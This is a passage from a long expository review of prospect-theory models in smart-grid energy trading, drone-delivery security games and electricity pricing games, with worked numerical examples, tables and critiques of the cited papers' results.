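The proof doesn't cover households for which some trades guarantee a gain and others don't, or the simulations, which use the 1992 exponent of 0.88. In every simulation, households took turns choosing their best trade until none of them wanted to change. This shows that those games have an equilibrium, but not that similar games always do. *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* studies non-concave games of this sort.

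### Results for nine households

The main simulation has nine households, each using between 10 and 30 kWh, with λ = 2.25 and a base price of $0.04. When the reference point is below −$2, the total load on the grid is about 145 kWh, close to the expected-utility prediction. It falls to about 130 kWh as the reference point rises to $0.50. With a higher reference point, households see more of the possible future profits as losses, so they sell more energy today or buy less.

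As the reference point rises further, the load recovers. Households then see today's profit as a loss too, so they store energy in the hope of a high price later. The effect fades as the reference point approaches $8, where every result is a loss. The 10 kWh example follows the same pattern of waiting, selling and waiting again.

El Rahi and colleagues also varied the strength of loss aversion, λ, and found that the load fell by up to 14% as λ rose from 2 to 6. A λ of 2 is close to the pooled estimate of 1.955, but 6 is about three times that estimate, so the 14% drop applies to unusually loss-averse households.

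The company's profit fell by up to 15% when it set its price as if households followed expected utility but they actually had reference points. The drop was largest at a reference point of $2 and almost zero below $1. In the earlier simulation, however, the load was lowest at a reference point of $0.50. One likely reason for the difference is that the company kept its base price fixed in that simulation but adjusted it in this one, which changed the profits that households compared with their reference points.

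A company may also serve several kinds of household. In a mixed group, households with a reference point of $1 began buying less when the base price reached −5 cents. Those that followed expected utility began at 2 cents, and those with a reference point of $3 began at 5 cents. A price rise could therefore reduce one group's demand but not another's.

A weakness of the model is that R stays the same whatever the company does. If households base their expected profits on past trades, a long period of low prices should lower their reference points. The company's best price this month could then differ from its best price a year later.

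### Why the teams chose different effects

In the storage game, a household doesn't know whether its neighbour will charge or sell, so the modellers used probability weighting to distort the probabilities of the neighbour's actions. In the trading game, households don't know the future price, and El Rahi and colleagues wanted to model how people judge an uncertain profit against what they had hoped for. They noted that earlier work combining prospect theory with leader-follower games had mostly used probability weighting.

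Framing and probability weighting can both apply to any uncertain prospect, because every such prospect has both outcomes and probabilities. *Prospect Theory for Enhanced Smart Grid Resilience Using Distributed Energy Storage* (El Rahi, Sanjab and colleagues, 2016) applies framing to uncertainty about other players. In its game, operators of small local grids decide how much energy to keep for emergencies without knowing how much the others have. Depending on the reference point, operators store either more or less than standard theory predicts.

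*Prospect theory for prosumer-centric energy trading in the smart grid* (El Rahi, Saad and colleagues, 2016) includes both framing and probability weighting in a model where households promise to sell a certain amount of wind power and pay a penalty if they fall short. Weighting makes the households more sensitive to the penalty, and they tend to sell less under prospect theory than under expected utility.

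The storage game with weighting alone cannot describe a household that avoids selling because it dreads a higher bill than usual. Saad and colleagues describe a separate version with framing, in which the reference point is what households would get by selling at the company's own price. Raising λ from 1 to 2 makes households charge more often in this version. But the main result they plot is the households' total value, which falls as the reference point rises. Some of that fall is automatic because the formula subtracts the reference point from the payoff, so the result provides little evidence about behaviour.

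The trading game has the opposite gap, because it cannot describe a household that waits for a rare price spike. Suppose the household with 10 kWh can still get $0.10 per kWh today, but tomorrow's price has a 5% chance of being $1.00 and is otherwise $0.05. Waiting earns $0.975 on average, slightly less than the $1.00 from selling today. With framing alone, the household sells today whether it counts gains and losses from zero or from $1.00. With the 1992 weights alone, the household values waiting at $1.75, so it waits. With both effects, it waits if it counts from zero and narrowly prefers to sell today if it counts from $1.00.

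The published numbers don't show which effect matters more. The crossings at $0.045 to $0.07 come from two households that choose between two actions, while the changes of 14% and 15% come from nine households that choose amounts and face an uncertain future price. Comparing the effects requires testing all the versions in one game, as in the table for household 2. In that table, framing had the larger effect at ordinary parameter values, but this result depends on the reference point.

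The reference point also matters in a recent model that includes both effects. In *A Decision-Making Framework for New Member Integration in Renewable Energy Communities*, Sadoine, Brihaye and De Grève (2026) simulate a group of five homes that share solar power and can admit one new member. Prospect theory leaves the group's choice unchanged in most of their cases. One exception is the case where a group with spare power wants to cut its carbon emissions and the candidates want the best financial return.

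Under expected utility, this group admits a household only if it buys a battery. If the candidates follow prospect theory and judge costs against the worst case they faced before joining, the group admits nobody. If they judge costs against what they would have paid under the same electricity prices, the group admits the same household as under expected utility. Both prospect theory versions use the same weighting function.

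### What a company could change by wording alone

Saad and colleagues' two bill letters show how a company could use the reference point without changing any price. Both let the customer keep a $450 monthly bill or join a new scheme with an even chance of paying $400 or $500, but one letter mentions credits and the other charges.

With the 1992 parameters for both effects, joining the scheme is equivalent to a guaranteed bill of $463 when the letter mentions credits, so the customer declines. When the letter mentions charges, the equivalent bill is $441, so the customer accepts. The wording changes the equivalent bill by about $22 a month. With framing alone, the equivalent bills are $454.50 and $445.50, a difference of $9.

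A company that wanted more people to join would send the letter about charges. The customers it won over would save nothing on average, and their bills would become less predictable.

However, the letter works only if it replaces the reference point the customer already has. A loss-averse customer who still compares each outcome with their usual $450 bill sees an even chance of gaining or losing $50 in both letters, and turns it down. If framing were the only effect, they would need an even chance of saving about $126 to accept an even chance of paying $50 more. People who know their usual bill may well reason this way. Saad and colleagues support their prediction with earlier research on prospect theory, not with a trial of the letters.

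### Tests with real households

All the results on storage and trading above come from calculations or simulations, with parameters taken mainly from laboratory gambles. Saad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments with electricity customers. In 2026, Sadoine and colleagues still knew of no parameter estimates for energy communities, and used the 1992 values and a second set that other researchers had suggested for organisations.

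Some members of the same teams did test how people sell stored power. Rajabpour, Glass and colleagues (2021), in *Prosumer Behavior*, had 57 homeowners play a daily game for ten weeks. They received imaginary solar power, which they could store or sell at a price that varied from $0.10 to $1.50 a unit. They kept the proceeds, which could be about $40 to $120 depending on how well they timed their sales.

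A player who maximised average earnings would have sold on only four days. Participants sold on 20 days on average. They often sold only part of what they had, whereas the standard model always predicts selling everything or nothing. Rajabpour and colleagues explained the early sales with a model in which people look only a limited number of days ahead. A short horizon, most commonly four to five days, fitted best for most participants.

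The experiment is good evidence that people sell too early, but weaker evidence of why. The limited-horizon model includes the standard model as a special case, so it can't fit the data worse. Rajabpour and colleagues did not fit prospect theory. Loss aversion could also cause early selling if people treat today's offer as their reference point, like the household that sold its 10 kWh when its reference point was $1.00. Fitting both models to the same daily choices would be a useful next step.

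Field experiments have tested how framing affects how much electricity people use, which is a separate decision from when to sell it. *Pro-Environmental Incentives and Loss Aversion* (2020) reports an experiment in which households could save electricity to earn a benefit for the environment, but no money for themselves. Households whose incentive was framed as a potential loss to the environment used 5% less electricity per month than a control group. That figure combines the effect of the incentive with the effect of its framing.

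Comparing a gain version of an incentive with a loss version separates the effect of framing from that of probability weighting. Kirchler and Gottweis, in *Loss Aversion and Energy Conservation*, describe a preregistered experiment with 1,233 households that included gain, loss and control groups. Under the registered plan for an Austrian trial, *The Power of Framing Loss Aversion and Energy Consumption*, the loss group starts with 40 points and loses up to 10 a week for saving too little, while the gain group earns points on the same scale. Each point is a ticket in a weekly prize draw. People may overweight their small chance of winning, but this should affect both groups, so a difference between them would point to framing.

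Results from one-off choices may not apply to households that trade every day. Saad and colleagues note that amateur collectors show the endowment effect but professional dealers do not. Many households may also leave daily trading to software. Sadoine and colleagues assume that a controller runs the batteries without distortion, and they apply prospect theory only to long-term decisions, such as whether to join a community or buy solar panels. People make these decisions rarely and have little chance to learn from experience, so framing and weighting may affect them more than the daily choice between charging and selling.

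## Drone deliveries under threat of attack

Each of the two household models leaves out one of the effects. *Prospect Theory for Enhanced Cyber-Physical Security of Drone Delivery Systems* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2017) includes both in one game. A vendor chooses a route for a drone flying from a warehouse to a customer, and an attacker chooses one point from which to bring the drone down or take control of it. The vendor wants to minimize the delivery time and the attacker wants to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

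If the attack succeeds, the vendor has to send a second drone from the warehouse. Suppose a route takes D minutes and passes the attacker's point after F minutes, and the attack succeeds with probability p. Ignoring the time needed to prepare a replacement, the average delivery time is

D + pF

A route that avoids the attacker's point takes D minutes for certain.

### Solving the game without prospect theory

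Suppose the vendor has two routes. The short one takes 24 minutes and passes point A after 15, where an attack succeeds 60% of the time. The long one takes 28 minutes and passes point B after 20, where an attack succeeds 20% of the time. The average delivery times in minutes are:

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at A | 33 | 28 |
| Attack at B | 24 | 32 |

A vendor who always used the same route would meet the attacker there every time, so the vendor randomises. If the vendor takes the short route with probability s, the average delivery time in minutes is 28 + 5s when the attacker is at A and 32 − 8s when the attacker is at B. The vendor chooses s to make the larger of these two times as small as possible. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves even for large networks. Here the larger time is smallest when the two are equal, at s =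 4/13, so the vendor takes the short route 31% of the time and the delivery takes 29.5 minutes on average.

The attacker maximizes the average time it can guarantee by going to A 62% of the time, which ensures an average of at least 29.5 minutes. The two guarantees are equal because of the minimax theorem, which holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), a paper on checking the work of quantum computers, relies on the same theorem. The two strategies together form a saddle point, which is what a Nash equilibrium is called in a zero-sum game.

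A simpler way to find the vendor's mix is to compare the average delay an attack adds to each route, which is 9 minutes on the short route and 4 on the long one. The vendor uses the routes in the inverse proportion, taking the short route 4 times for every 9 times it takes the long one.

### Where each effect enters

The model applies probability weighting to p, the chance that an attack succeeds. It replaces p with w(p), using Prelec's function, so the perceived average time is D + w(p)F. It does not distort the probabilities of the players' own choices, whereas households in the storage game distorted the probabilities of their neighbour's choices.

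Framing applies to the result. Both players compare the perceived average with a target time, which is 30 minutes in this example. A time below 30 is a gain for the vendor and a loss for the attacker, and a time above 30 is the reverse. Suppose both players have a λ of 5, use the true probabilities and have a straight-line value function. The values are then:

| Route and attack point | Average time | Value to vendor | Value to attacker |
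|---|---|---|---|
| Short, A | 33 | −15 | 3 |
| Short, B | 24 | 6 | −30 |
| Long, A | 28 | 2 | −10 |
| Long, B | 32 | −10 | 2 |

Each player multiplies their own losses by 5, so one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. The game now has two payoff matrices, and the minimax theorem applies only to games with one. Each player can still solve a linear program for their own matrix, in which case the vendor would take the short route 36% of the time and the attacker would go to A 71% of the time. But a vendor who knew the attacker's probabilities would always take the long route, so these strategies are not a saddle point.

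Weighting alone wouldn't cause this problem if both players had the same weighting function. They would misjudge the delivery times in the same way and still share one matrix.

### Why both effects favour the short route

In the two-route example, both effects lead the vendor to take the short, riskier route more often, but for different reasons.

A low weighting parameter makes all uncertain chances look similar. At 0.1, Prelec's function gives the 60% chance of a successful attack at A a weight of 0.39, and the 20% chance at B a weight of 0.35. The vendor thinks an attack would add about 6 minutes to the short route and 7 to the long one, so the short route no longer looks more dangerous. With weighting but no framing, the vendor takes the short route 54% of the time, compared with 33% at a parameter of 0.9. The attacker also goes to A more often (85% of the time). The true average delivery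 time rises from 29.5 to 30.3 minutes.

Loss aversion instead changes how much the delays matter, by multiplying only the minutes beyond the 30-minute target by λ. An attack makes the short route 9 minutes slower, with 3 of those minutes past the target. It makes the long route 4 minutes slower, with 2 past the target. At λ = 5, the harm from an attack rises from 9 to 21 on the short route and from 4 to 12 on the long one. The long route is still safer, but its relative advantage is smaller, so the vendor uses it less. The short route's share rises from 31% to 36%, and to 38% at λ = 10.

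This explanation assumes that the vendor plans against the worst case using their own matrix. In a Nash equilibrium of the game with two matrices, the vendor's mix must keep the attacker indifferent, as in Ochs's game. A loss-averse attacker especially dislikes fast deliveries, so the vendor would have to use the short route less often, 27% of the time at λ = 5. Loss aversion could therefore have the opposite effect on players who had learned to predict each other.

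Some of these parameter values are extreme. A λ of 10 is about five times the pooled estimate of 1.955, and a weighting parameter of 0.1 is far below the 0.65 that roughly matches the 1992 curve. At more ordinary values, the short route's share is only 33% with λ = 2 and no weighting, and 39% with a weighting parameter of 0.65 and no framing.

### Separating weighting from loss aversion

The effect of weighting also depends on how loss averse the vendor is. The next table gives the share of deliveries sent by the short route in the two-route example when the vendor plans with their own matrix.

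| Vendor's preferences include | Weighting parameter 0.9 | Weighting parameter 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting only | 33% | 54% |
| Weighting and framing, λ = 5 | 41% | 82% |

The same change in weighting has about twice as large an effect when the vendor is loss averse. At a weighting parameter of 0.1, an attack at A makes the short route's perceived average 29.9 minutes, just under the 30-minute target, so the vendor counts it as a gain and loss aversion no longer applies. The long route's perceived average under attack rises to 35 minutes, and the vendor counts every minute over 30 five times.

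Varying the weighting parameter therefore doesn't isolate the effect of probability weighting if the players are loss averse throughout. To isolate it, a modeller would need to drop the value function and use the perceived times directly.

### Averaging first or valuing first

The model also applies the value function later than usual. In prospect theory, a person values each outcome before weighting it, but the players in this model first calculate the perceived average time and then value that single number.

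Averaging delivery times before comparing them with the target can change a loss into a gain. For example, a 28-minute route might have an attack point 20 minutes along, where an attack succeeds 5% of the time. A successful attack adds 20 minutes, so the average is 28 + 0.05 × 20 = 29 minutes. That is one minute under the 30-minute target, so the model counts the route as a gain.

But the delivery never takes 29 minutes. It takes 28 minutes with probability 0.95 and 48 minutes with probability 0.05, which is either a gain of 2 or a loss of 18. With λ = 5, true probabilities and a straight-line value function, valuing each outcome separately gives

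0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 5 × 18 = −2.6

The vendor should therefore see the route as a net loss. It is still a loss with the 1992 exponent of 0.88, which gives a total of −1.4.

Adding probability weighting can hide the difference between the two methods. Under the averaging method, the perceived time is 28 + 20w(0.05), which stays below 30 only if the weighting parameter is above about 0.76. At 0.65, the perceived time is 30.6 minutes, so both methods give a loss. They would still give different results for other routes, because the averaging method assigns the same value to a risky route and a certain delivery with the same perceived average. Under that method, the value function can't make anyone risk averse or risk seeking about the attack. A vendor who knew where the attacker was would choose the same route with or without framing, because v is always higher for a shorter average time.

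The order can reverse the effect of loss aversion on the vendor's mix. If attacks at B in the two-route example succeed only 5% of the time, as on the long route just described, the vendor takes the short route 10% of the time without either effect. At λ = 5, the averaging method lowers this to 5%, because the long route's average delivery time stays within the target even under attack. Valuing each outcome separately raises it to 13%, because the vendor takes into account the possible 48-minute delivery.

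### The 2019 version

The later model, in *A Game of Drones* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2019), uses cumulative prospect theory and values each possible delivery time separately. The attacker can also strike replacement drones, so a delivery can fail several times. The players now weight the probabilities of the final delivery times. These probabilities combine the attacker's random choice of location with the chance that an attack succeeds. The model also covers the reverse case, where the drone is the intruder and the "attacker" is a defence system.

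The attacker first commits to a set of probabilities, and the drone's operator then picks a route. *Where to Hide the Traps* notes that committing first neither helps nor hurts in a zero-sum game, so this change alone would not affect the undistorted prediction. The change is useful once the players value times differently. The attacker can work out how the operator will respond to each set of probabilities and choose the best one, so the model doesn't need a saddle point.

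The simulated network has eight attack points and 18 routes. The shortest route takes 16.8 time units and passes the three points where attacks are most likely to succeed. If the attacker stayed at one point known to the operator, a detour would keep the delivery time to 18.1. When the attacker randomises and neither player has prospect theory preferences, the operator takes a 21.1-unit route through safer points, and the expected delivery time is about 23.

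When framing and probability weighting are combined, their effect on the expected delivery time depends on the target time. At a target of 15, the expected time is 7.5% shorter than without them. Every delivery misses that target, so the operator sees only losses and takes the risky shortest route. The attacker sees only gains and chooses the safe option of covering the last three points, since every route must pass one of them. This makes the shortest route less dangerous than usual. At a target of 30, the attacker covers more points, the operator takes safer and longer routes, and the expected time is 14.4% longer than without the two effects.

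Sanjab and colleagues conclude that these preferences are more likely to hurt the operator than to help it. Part of their evidence is that the operator beats its target only when the target is 30 or 35, whereas without the two effects it also does so at 25, a difference at only one of the targets they tried. No strategy could have met the targets of 10 and 15, because even the shortest route takes longer.

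In other runs, only the operator has prospect theory preferences. At a weighting parameter of 0.25, the expected delivery time is 21.5% longer than without either effect. The operator treats all routes as almost equally risky and chooses one that passes a heavily attacked point. Against the same attacker, the best route would have cut the expected time by 30.3%. The two-route example showed the same pattern, with strong weighting making the routes seem similarly risky and causing delays. But the loss aversion parameter λ is 2.5 in these runs, so the delay can't be attributed to weighting alone.

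Stronger loss aversion seems to reduce the delay. As λ rises from 1 to 5, the extra delivery time falls from 4.14% to 1.3%. One plausible reason is that the operator values very late deliveries separately, so a higher λ makes risky routes less attractive. In the original two-route example, late deliveries counted only as part of an average, and a higher λ led the vendor to take more risk. But the network, the target and the attacker's preferences also differ between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that the order of calculation caused the difference.

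The small difference could also come from the search method. The program always finds the operator's best route because it checks all 18. The attacker's best mix of attack probabilities is harder to find, since a tiny change in them can make the operator switch routes, and the search that Sanjab and colleagues use may miss it. A change of three percentage points on one network is therefore weak evidence about loss aversion in general.

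A related model in *Prospect Theoretic Approach to Pursuit-Evasion Differential Games* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows more clearly why each outcome needs its own value. A pursuer and an evader are uncertain how heavily the distance between them will count in the final score, and their reference point is the average score. If they valued only the average, they would be comparing it with itself, so the result would always be zero and framing would have no effect. Because they value each possible score, framing and probability weighting can change how they move. The two effects help the pursuer in some cases and the evader in others, and can allow captures that would otherwise be impossible.

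### Would real operators behave this way?

Neither drone paper tests its predictions on people. The 2019 paper notes that the drone would follow its route automatically, and assumes the distortions come from the person who designs the routing policy. That person could use software to calculate average delivery times, which would remove much of the reason to expect probability weighting. Missing a delivery target could still matter to them, especially for urgent medical supplies.

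Experiments on a related problem give some support for weighting. In *Morshed* (2020), people divided a defence budget among the connections in a computer network. One network included a connection that was never worth defending, however strongly a person weighted probabilities, but only 29% of participants spent nothing on it. The paper attributes this to a tendency to spread resources, separate from probability weighting, and concludes that its experiments support a model with both. An attacker with the same tendency might cover many points for reasons unrelated to the target time, and an analyst using a drone model with only framing and weighting could mistake this for one of those effects.

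## A pricing game with many equilibria

Most of the games so far have had one or a few equilibria. In *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (2025), Ashok Krishnan K.S., Hélène Le Cadre and Ana Bušić study a game that has infinitely many under expected utility, and ask which of them remain equilibria when customers follow prospect theory.

A coordinator sells electricity to N customers in two stages. Each customer plans to use an amount y and buys an amount x early in the day at a fixed price p. Later they buy the missing y − x at a random price ξ, or get a refund at that price if they bought too much. The customers also share a target, which is that their average purchase X should match their average planned use Y. A customer's payoff is

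b − a(X − Y)² − px − (y − x)ξ

where b is a constant and a sets the size of the shared penalty. The paper's example has two customers who plan to use 7 and 4 units, with a = 0.5 and b = 10. The late price is 10 with probability 0.25 and 50 with probability 0.75, so it averages 40.

### Why there are so many equilibria

Suppose customers care only about their average payoff. Buying one more unit early costs p, saves 40 on average, and changes the shared penalty by an amount that depends only on everyone's total. A customer is content when these three effects cancel out:

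40 − p = (2a/N)(X − Y)

Both customers face the same condition, and it doesn't mention how they divide the total. In the example it becomes

total purchases = 11 − 4(p − 40)

At a price of 40, any two purchases that add up to 11 are an equilibrium, because if one customer buys one unit more, the other's best response is to buy one less. At a price of 39, the same is true of any two purchases that add up to 15. If the customers faced different prices or penalties, there would be an equilibrium only if (p − 40)/a were the same for both.

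The splits differ in risk. At a price of 40, a first customer who buys the planned 7 units gets −270 for certain when the target is met. If the customers buy 5 and 6 instead, the first customer gets −210 when the late price is low and −290 when it is high, which still averages −270.

### What a curved value function does

*How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* applies a value function v to the whole payoff and keeps the true probabilities. It assumes v is smooth, increasing and concave. If v is strictly concave or strictly convex for some customer, every equilibrium in which that customer's payoff is uncertain disappears.

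When only the first customer is risk averse, only one of the original equilibria survives at each price. At a price of 39, the first customer buys exactly 7 units and the second buys 8, so the risk-neutral customer carries all the risk. In larger groups, each additional risk-averse customer removes another dimension from the set of surviving equilibria. If everyone is risk averse, only the planned purchases survive, and only at a price of 40. New equilibria can appear at other prices.

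The paper's strongest result assumes that v(z) = 1 − exp(−kz) and that all customers face the same penalties and prices. Under these assumptions, every price has exactly one equilibrium, in which all customers depart from their plans by the same amount.

This v is a standard model of risk aversion in expected utility theory. It has no reference point, because measuring payoffs from a different level only rescales v and leaves every choice the same. The theorem is therefore about curvature, and it contrasts risk aversion with "rational" behaviour. The curvature is extreme at k = 0.1, the value used in the simulations. An even chance of winning or losing 40 is then as bad as losing 33 for certain. Under the 1992 value function, the same gamble is as bad as losing about 9.

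### Curvature that acts like changed probabilities

The proof depends on how v changes the value of one more unit. A customer's total value is the sum of qₖv(Jₖ), where qₖ is the probability of late price ξₖ and Jₖ is the payoff at that price. When x rises slightly, each term changes by qₖv′(Jₖ) times the change in the payoff. Setting the sum to zero gives the same condition as before, except that the average late price of 40 is replaced by an average that uses these apparent probabilities:

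apparent probability of ξₖ = qₖv′(Jₖ) / (sum of qⱼv′(Jⱼ) over all late prices)

A concave v is steeper at low payoffs, so bad outcomes count for more. Which outcome is bad depends on what the customer has bought. With the exponential v and k = 0.1:

| Early purchase | Apparent chance of the high price | Apparent average price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 above plan | 52% | 31.0 |
| Exactly as planned | 75% | 40.0 |
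| 0.25 below plan | 89% | 45.6 |

Someone who has bought too little fears the high price, while someone who has bought too much fears the low one. A weighting function, by contrast, assigns a weight to the 75% chance regardless of the size of the payoffs. An analyst who inferred probabilities from small changes in purchases could still mistake this kind of risk aversion for probability weighting.

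The formula also explains why one equilibrium remains. All customers face the same total, so they must have the same apparent average price, which means they must all fall short of their plans by the same amount, d. That leaves

p − (2a/N)d = apparent average price at d

As d rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they are equal at only one value of d. At a price of 41, each customer buys 0.03 units less than planned, and the total is 10.9. Risk-neutral customers would cut the total from 11 to 7.

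### The same game with probability weighting

*How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* defines a weighting function in its introduction to prospect theory but never uses it in the game. The game is easy to solve with weighting alone, because the payoff is linear in ξ. If the decision weights add up to 1, weighting only replaces the average late price with a perceived average, m.

Under the cumulative rule, m depends on which price is better for the customer. Someone who has bought less than planned hopes for the low price, and someone who has bought more hopes for the high one. The ranking therefore reverses when a purchase crosses the planned amount, and m jumps. The paper's definition counts from the best outcome, as the cumulative rule does for gains. With the 1992 curve, a 25% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.291 and a 75% chance gets 0.568, so

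below plan: m = 0.291 × 10 + 0.709 × 50 = 38.4

above plan: m = 0.432 × 10 + 0.568 × 50 = 32.7

The two averages differ because 0.291 and 0.568 add up to less than 1, which is the subcertainty of the Allais problem.

There is still a continuum of equilibria with both customers at or below their planned purchases, and another with both at or above them, but each is only a segment of a line like the original one. At a price of 39, the total is 8.5 and neither customer buys more than planned, so the first customer can buy anything from 4.5 to 7 units. At a price of 32, the total is 13.9 and the first customer can buy from 7 to 9.9. One customer can't buy more than planned while the other buys less, because the same total would have to satisfy two different values of m. At prices between 32.7 and 38.4, the only equilibrium is for both to buy exactly what they planned.

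The result changes if customers treat their bills as losses, as they are when measured from zero, because cumulative probabilities are then counted from the worst outcome. With the 1992 curve for losses, m is 35.1 below plan and 38.3 above it, so the jump is in the opposite direction. Each customer now prefers to gamble by buying well above or well below plan. At prices outside the range from 35.1 to 38.3, there is still a continuum of equilibria. At a price of 34, for example, the first customer can buy anything from 13.4 to 17.6 units out of a total of 28.0. Inside the range, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies unless a limit on purchases stops one customer from moving further.

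Now suppose customers have a true reference point and compare their payoff with what they would get from buying the planned amount and meeting the target. Any other purchase near the plan then risks a loss. The next table gives the early prices at which planned purchases are an equilibrium. For framing, it uses a straight-line value function with λ = 2.25.

| Customers' preferences include | Prices at which planned purchases are an equilibrium |
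|---|---|
| Neither effect | 40 only, as one of infinitely many |
| Exponential curvature | 40 only, as the sole equilibrium |
| Weighting only, counting from the best outcome | 32.7 to 38.4 |
| Weighting only, counting from the worst outcome | None |
| Framing only | 32.9 to 44.8 |
| Both framing and weighting | 28.5 to 43.2 |

Loss-averse customers stick to their plans over a wide range of prices, whereas customers with exponential curvature adjust slightly to every change. At a price of 40, framing alone also reduces the continuum of equilibria to one. Either curvature or loss aversion in the value function can therefore select an equilibrium, but the two imply different responses to a tariff.

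### What happens to the tariff

The game has a continuum of equilibria, so the coordinator needs a rule to predict which one will occur. *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* uses a fairness rule that picks the equilibrium where everyone departs equally from their plan. The exponential v produces equal departures without such a rule.

The paper then tries two goals for the coordinator. The first rewards a high price and penalises purchases that differ from customers' plans. For risk-neutral customers, the best price is 53.3. In the exponential simulation, prices could range only from 1 to 50, and the coordinator chose 50, as it would have for risk-neutral customers under the same limit. A second simulation used a value function that is logarithmic for gains and linear for losses. It capped prices at 65, and the coordinator chose 65.

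The increase above 53.3 makes sense because risk-averse customers buy nearly as much as planned even when the early price is high, to avoid the late price. The coordinator is in effect charging them for insurance. At a price of 50, each exponential customer buys only 0.86 units less than planned, while a risk-neutral customer would buy 20 units less, which means selling in advance. With no ceiling, the best price for exponential customers would be about 66.7.

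The second goal is to maximise the customers' total payoff. The paper calls this economic efficiency, although the total leaves out the coordinator's revenue and costs. The exponential simulation gives a price of 1, the lowest allowed, and the logarithmic one gives 5. The paper concludes that irrationality can lower tariffs, but the two-customer example doesn't support this. The total payoff in that example is 20 − 11p with risk-neutral customers and the fairness rule, so the coordinator would also choose the lowest price if purchases were unlimited.

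### Finding an equilibrium when v has a kink or is convex

The usual value function violates the assumptions behind these results because it has a kink at the reference point and is convex for losses. Existence proofs for finite games, such as the one in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*, cover players who mix between a finite number of actions, whereas these customers choose one amount from a continuous range.

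*Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025), by Fochesato, Pokou and colleagues, handles both problems with a weaker kind of equilibrium. Where a player's value is smooth, its slope must be zero. At a kink, zero only needs to lie between the slopes on the two sides. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, and that a step-by-step search using random samples converges to one under further assumptions.

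Planned purchases can pass this test even when players would gain by changing them. In the two-customer game with weights counted from the worst outcome, planned purchases pass at a price of 36.5, but each customer would gain by buying either a little more or a little less, because the customer's utility has a local minimum at the kink. The existence proof therefore guarantees only a candidate equilibrium, which a modeller still has to check.

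The model includes a value function and a version of Prelec's weighting function. In Fochesato and colleagues' slides, however, the weighting function transforms the random quantity itself, and the expectation uses the distribution of the transformed quantity. This changes the outcomes as well as their weights, so the effect is hard to compare with probability weighting in other games.

They measure the damage with a "price of irrationality", which is the players' total profit under prospect theory divided by their total profit under expected utility. Both totals are averages over a chosen share of the worst cases, calculated with the true probabilities. Pokou, Fochesato and Le Cadre (2024) had already used the term in *Tariff Versus Sanction Under Bounded Rationality*, for a model of gas trade between Europe, Asia and Russia.

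The ratio is easy to misread when the totals are losses, because a value below 1 then means that the customers with the exponential v did better. In the two-customer example at a price of 41, the worst 75% of cases are those with the high late price. In those cases the customers together lose 471 if they are risk neutral and 432 if they have the exponential v, a ratio of 0.92. Their average combined loss over all cases is about 431 either way.

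Fochesato and colleagues also prove that in their version of the electricity game, the average purchase under prospect theory approaches the average under expected utility as the number of customers grows. This result doesn't extend to exponential customers. At a price of 45, their individual shortfall approaches 0.21 units as the group grows, while the risk-neutral shortfall grows by 5 units with each added customer until it reaches a trading limit.

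### Two methods from 2026

Under expected utility, the pricing game has a potential, a single function that rises whenever a customer improves their own payoff. Its highest points are equilibria, so a computer can search for one by repeatedly increasing the function. If v is applied to the whole payoff, including the shared penalty, the game no longer has a potential. Two papers from 2026 restore it by changing the model so that v and the weights apply only to each player's individual reward.

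The first, from May, is *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026). Its method allows kinks but requires each player's value to be concave in their own action. Each step constructs a simpler curve that touches the potential at the current point and lies below it everywhere else, then moves to the top of that curve. To choose among many equilibria, the modeller can add a small penalty that leaves the potential with one peak. At that peak, no player could gain more than a small, known amount in the original game by switching actions.

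Letting players take turns choosing their best action can fail. In Krishnan K.S. and colleagues' example, two players each receive

5 − |x₁ + x₂| − 0.1(x₁² + x₂²)

Both players get 5 at (0, 0). At (4, −4) they get only 1.8, but neither can do better by moving alone, because their actions would no longer sum to zero. Players who take turns can get stuck there, while the new method moves both at once and reaches (0, 0). This example has no uncertainty, so neither framing nor weighting causes the problem.

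Loss aversion causes less trouble here than the example might suggest. The paper proves that if the shared part of the payoff is smooth, every equilibrium is a peak of the potential, even if the individual value functions have kinks. Taking turns then also works if the small penalty is added.

This model includes probability weighting, but its numerical examples use true probabilities. The model also fixes the weights in advance, which is a problem for its electricity example. In that example, a random factor multiplies the amount bought above or below a threshold. The ranking of outcomes reverses at the threshold, as it does in the pricing game, so the weights should change there.

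The November paper, *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games*, allows v to be convex for losses but requires it to be smooth, which rules out the usual kink. Its main condition is that climbing the potential can stop only at a point where the potential is highest. Under this condition, the same method reaches an equilibrium, and the remaining gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The condition is demanding, but the paper shows that it holds in an example with three sellers.

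Each seller chooses a quantity to sell at a random price of 0.5, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A shared penalty keeps their quantities close to 5 and close to each other. The paper reports the equilibrium without framing or weighting, with weighting alone and with both. The next table shows total sales in these cases, and adds framing alone and a second way of ranking the outcomes.

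| | True probabilities | Weights counted from the worst outcome | Weights counted from the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value equals money | 37.3 | 40.5 | 37.1 |
| S-shaped value function | 17.1 | 17.2 | 17.6 |

The value function cuts predicted sales by more than half because every outcome at these equilibria is a gain, and the paper's v levels off quickly for gains. For the first seller, doubling a gain from 2 to 4 raises its value by only 4%, compared with 84% under the 1992 function. A model with ordinary curvature should therefore predict a much smaller fall in sales.

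The paper reports that weighting alone raises sales, the opposite effect. This result depends on adding up probabilities from the worst outcome, which gives the highest price a weight of 0.36 and raises the perceived average price from 1.05 to 1.20. Adding them up from the best outcome, as is standard for gains, gives the highest price a weight of 0.26 and lowers the perceived average to 1.04, so weighting slightly lowers sales.

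With the S-shaped value function, weighting raises sales only slightly under both rankings. The sellers hardly value extra revenue when the price is already 1 or 2, so the extra weight on the highest price makes almost no difference. The weight on the lowest price matters more, because selling more at that price still brings a noticeable gain.
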